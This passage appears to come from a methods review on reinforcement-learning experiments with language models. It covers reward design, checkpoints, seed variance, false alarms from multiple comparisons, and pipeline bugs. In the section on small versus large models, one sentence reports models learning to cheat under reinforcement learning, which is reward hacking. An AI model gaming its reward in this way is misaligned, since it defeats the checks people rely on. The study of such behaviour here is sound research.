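Few published experiments cross even two of the four factors, but the ones that do show strong interactions. In the AIME experiment by Clay and colleagues, partial credit far outperformed a pass-or-fail reward when training began from the unmodified model, but the two rewards gave almost the same result (86.7% and 85.9%) when it began from a copy already trained on the answer. An experiment with only one of these starting models would have shown either a large effect of the reward or almost none, depending on the model.

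Mao and colleagues trained checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on synthetic arithmetic, running each checkpoint separately with true and random rewards. For checkpoints from early in pretraining, neither reward improved average accuracy by more than half a point. At the end of pretraining, true rewards added 79.5 points and random rewards added 4.3. For a checkpoint from soon after midtraining began, random rewards alone added 26.8 points. Matching checkpoints by starting accuracy doesn't remove these differences, since two that began at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with true rewards.

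The closest precedent for the reward part of the design is a later experiment by Kirouane and Petrocheilos. They started from a Qwen model that they had fine-tuned to reason in the language of the question, and trained four copies with the same data, seed and number of steps, changing only the reward. They set their rules for interpreting the results beforehand. Each run took about 78 GPU-hours.

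| Reward | Reasons in Greek on Greek questions (%) | Omits the required answer line (%) | Obeys "reason in English" on Greek questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 98.0 | 24.1 | 44.8 |
| Random | 98.1 | 22.1 | 44.1 |
| Correctness, format and finishing in time | 98.2 | 2.5 | 48.8 |
| With a term for the question's language | 98.0 | 5.6 | 45.9 |
| With a term for obeying language instructions | 98.3 | 2.8 | 53.9 |

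The fall in missing answer lines is convincing even though each reward had only one run, because all three informative rewards produced it and the random one didn't. The 9-point rise in obedience is less certain because it rests mainly on one run. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had decided in advance to call obedience "trainable" only if it rose by at least 15 points and reached 60%, so they reported the rise as a smaller effect that didn't meet their criteria.

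The model kept reasoning in Greek, a habit it had learned in SFT, even though the reward did not directly encourage it. This is mild evidence against erosion. But the run was small, with 16,000 responses, and it trained only added adapter weights.

### Variation between training seeds

Average benchmark scores can be fairly stable between runs. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) repeated two GRPO configurations three times each. The standard deviation of average accuracy was 0.9 percentage points in one and 0.2 in the other, but the standard deviation on AIME, which had only 30 problems, reached 5.1. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), two seeds differed by at most 2.1 points on all but one benchmark. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fitted curves to three runs of one recipe and found that the predicted performance ceiling varied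 by at most 0.015.

Part of this variation comes from the evaluation. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), Raoof and colleagues evaluated one checkpoint twice to separate evaluation noise from differences between runs, and attributed most of the variation on individual benchmarks to evaluation noise. Sampling the same checkpoint twice separates these two sources when measuring a quirk. But more samples can't replace more runs. *What Broke & Why* accepts a single seed for measurements such as generation speed, but not for a two-point gain from reinforcement learning.

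Quirks can vary much more across seeds than average scores do. In three fine-tuning runs by Kirouane and Petrocheilos that differed only in seed, the model omitted the answer line 3%, 10% and 41% of the time, while the reasoning stayed in Greek in all three. These were SFT runs, so reinforcement learning may behave differently, but how much one habit varies across seeds is evidently a poor predictor of how much another will.

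Three runs also give a poor estimate of the variation between runs. From their three accuracy scores, Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. *CRAX* (2026), which tested reinforcement learning on simulated control tasks without language models, found that the average confidence interval shrank from about 90% at two seeds to 40% at three and 22% at five. A close result therefore needs at least five seeds.

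Averages can be misleading when a behaviour is near the threshold for learning, as in the key-and-hammer game of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, where most runs learned to switch tools everywhere or nowhere. Suppose a quirk takes over in half of all runs under either of two rewards. With one run per reward, the two results will differ by chance half the time. With three runs per reward, the counts of runs with the quirk will still differ by two or more about 22% of the time. It's better to report the result of every run, not just the average.

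Shortening runs to fit in more seeds is risky, because many short runs could all miss a quirk that would appear in one long run. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues divided a fixed budget into one, two, four or eight fresh starts, the model learned to switch at least once in 9, 7, 5 and 3 of 10 trials, respectively.

Repeating only the reinforcement learning can also give false confidence. Li and colleagues trained small transformers without a KL penalty on choices between two equally rewarded tokens. They used three pretrained models, three pairs of tokens and two training methods, with eight seeds for each combination. In 17 of the 18 combinations, all eight seeds favoured the same token, but the favoured token matched the model's average starting preference in only five of nine cases. A researcher could easily mistake such a consistent preference for an effect of the reward. Testing a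 second pretrained model, or adding a run with a KL penalty, would help reveal the mistake.

### Other errors in a combined experiment

Crossing four factors produces many comparisons, and some will look interesting by chance. If a researcher tracks 20 unrelated traits that haven't changed, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Choosing the quirk that grew most in the released model also exaggerates that growth, because chance probably contributed to it. The researcher should choose the quirk from one set of responses, then measure it on fresh prompts and in new runs. Before training begins, they should also write down the few comparisons that will decide the question.

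Comparing runs too early can also mislead. In *Where and What to Reward?*, scores on a coding benchmark ranged from 7.3 to 73.2 after one pass through the data, mostly because some runs had learned the response format sooner. From the fifth pass on, the scores were similar.

Comparing runs at equal task scores helps, but a run with random rewards may never reach the score of one with true rewards, so those two need to be compared at equal drift from the starting model. Models with equal scores can also differ. Li and colleagues trained one small transformer with SFT and another with KL-penalised reinforcement learning to almost the same reward (0.693 and 0.691). After training, the reinforcement learning model used information irrelevant to the reward as much as before, while the SFT model had mostly stopped using it.

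Software faults can turn one version of the experiment into another. In a pilot by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, the code didn't pass the language instruction to the reward function, so the term for obeying it scored zero without an error message. They then changed the training code so that it wouldn't start without prompts containing language instructions, and would check afterwards that the instructions had reached the reward function. Logging each term's score for every response would catch most such faults.

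Small models take little enough compute to train with several seeds, but their results may not hold for larger models. Without a KL penalty, Li and colleagues' small transformers settled on one token in each group regardless of context, whereas the Qwen models exaggerated preferences that still depended on context. Khalifa and colleagues found that a 3B model learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, while a 7B model from the same family needed examples of cheating first and then cheated more often. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a 0.8B model to use a search tool and concluded that small models need their own studies of reward design rather than scaled-down copies of large-model recipes.

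This is why the plan includes step 6. If removing the suspected term stops the quirk in a 7B model but not in a 32B one, the smaller model's result can't explain the larger model's quirk. Two seeds per reward are enough to detect a big difference in the larger runs, but not to confirm a share such as 62%.
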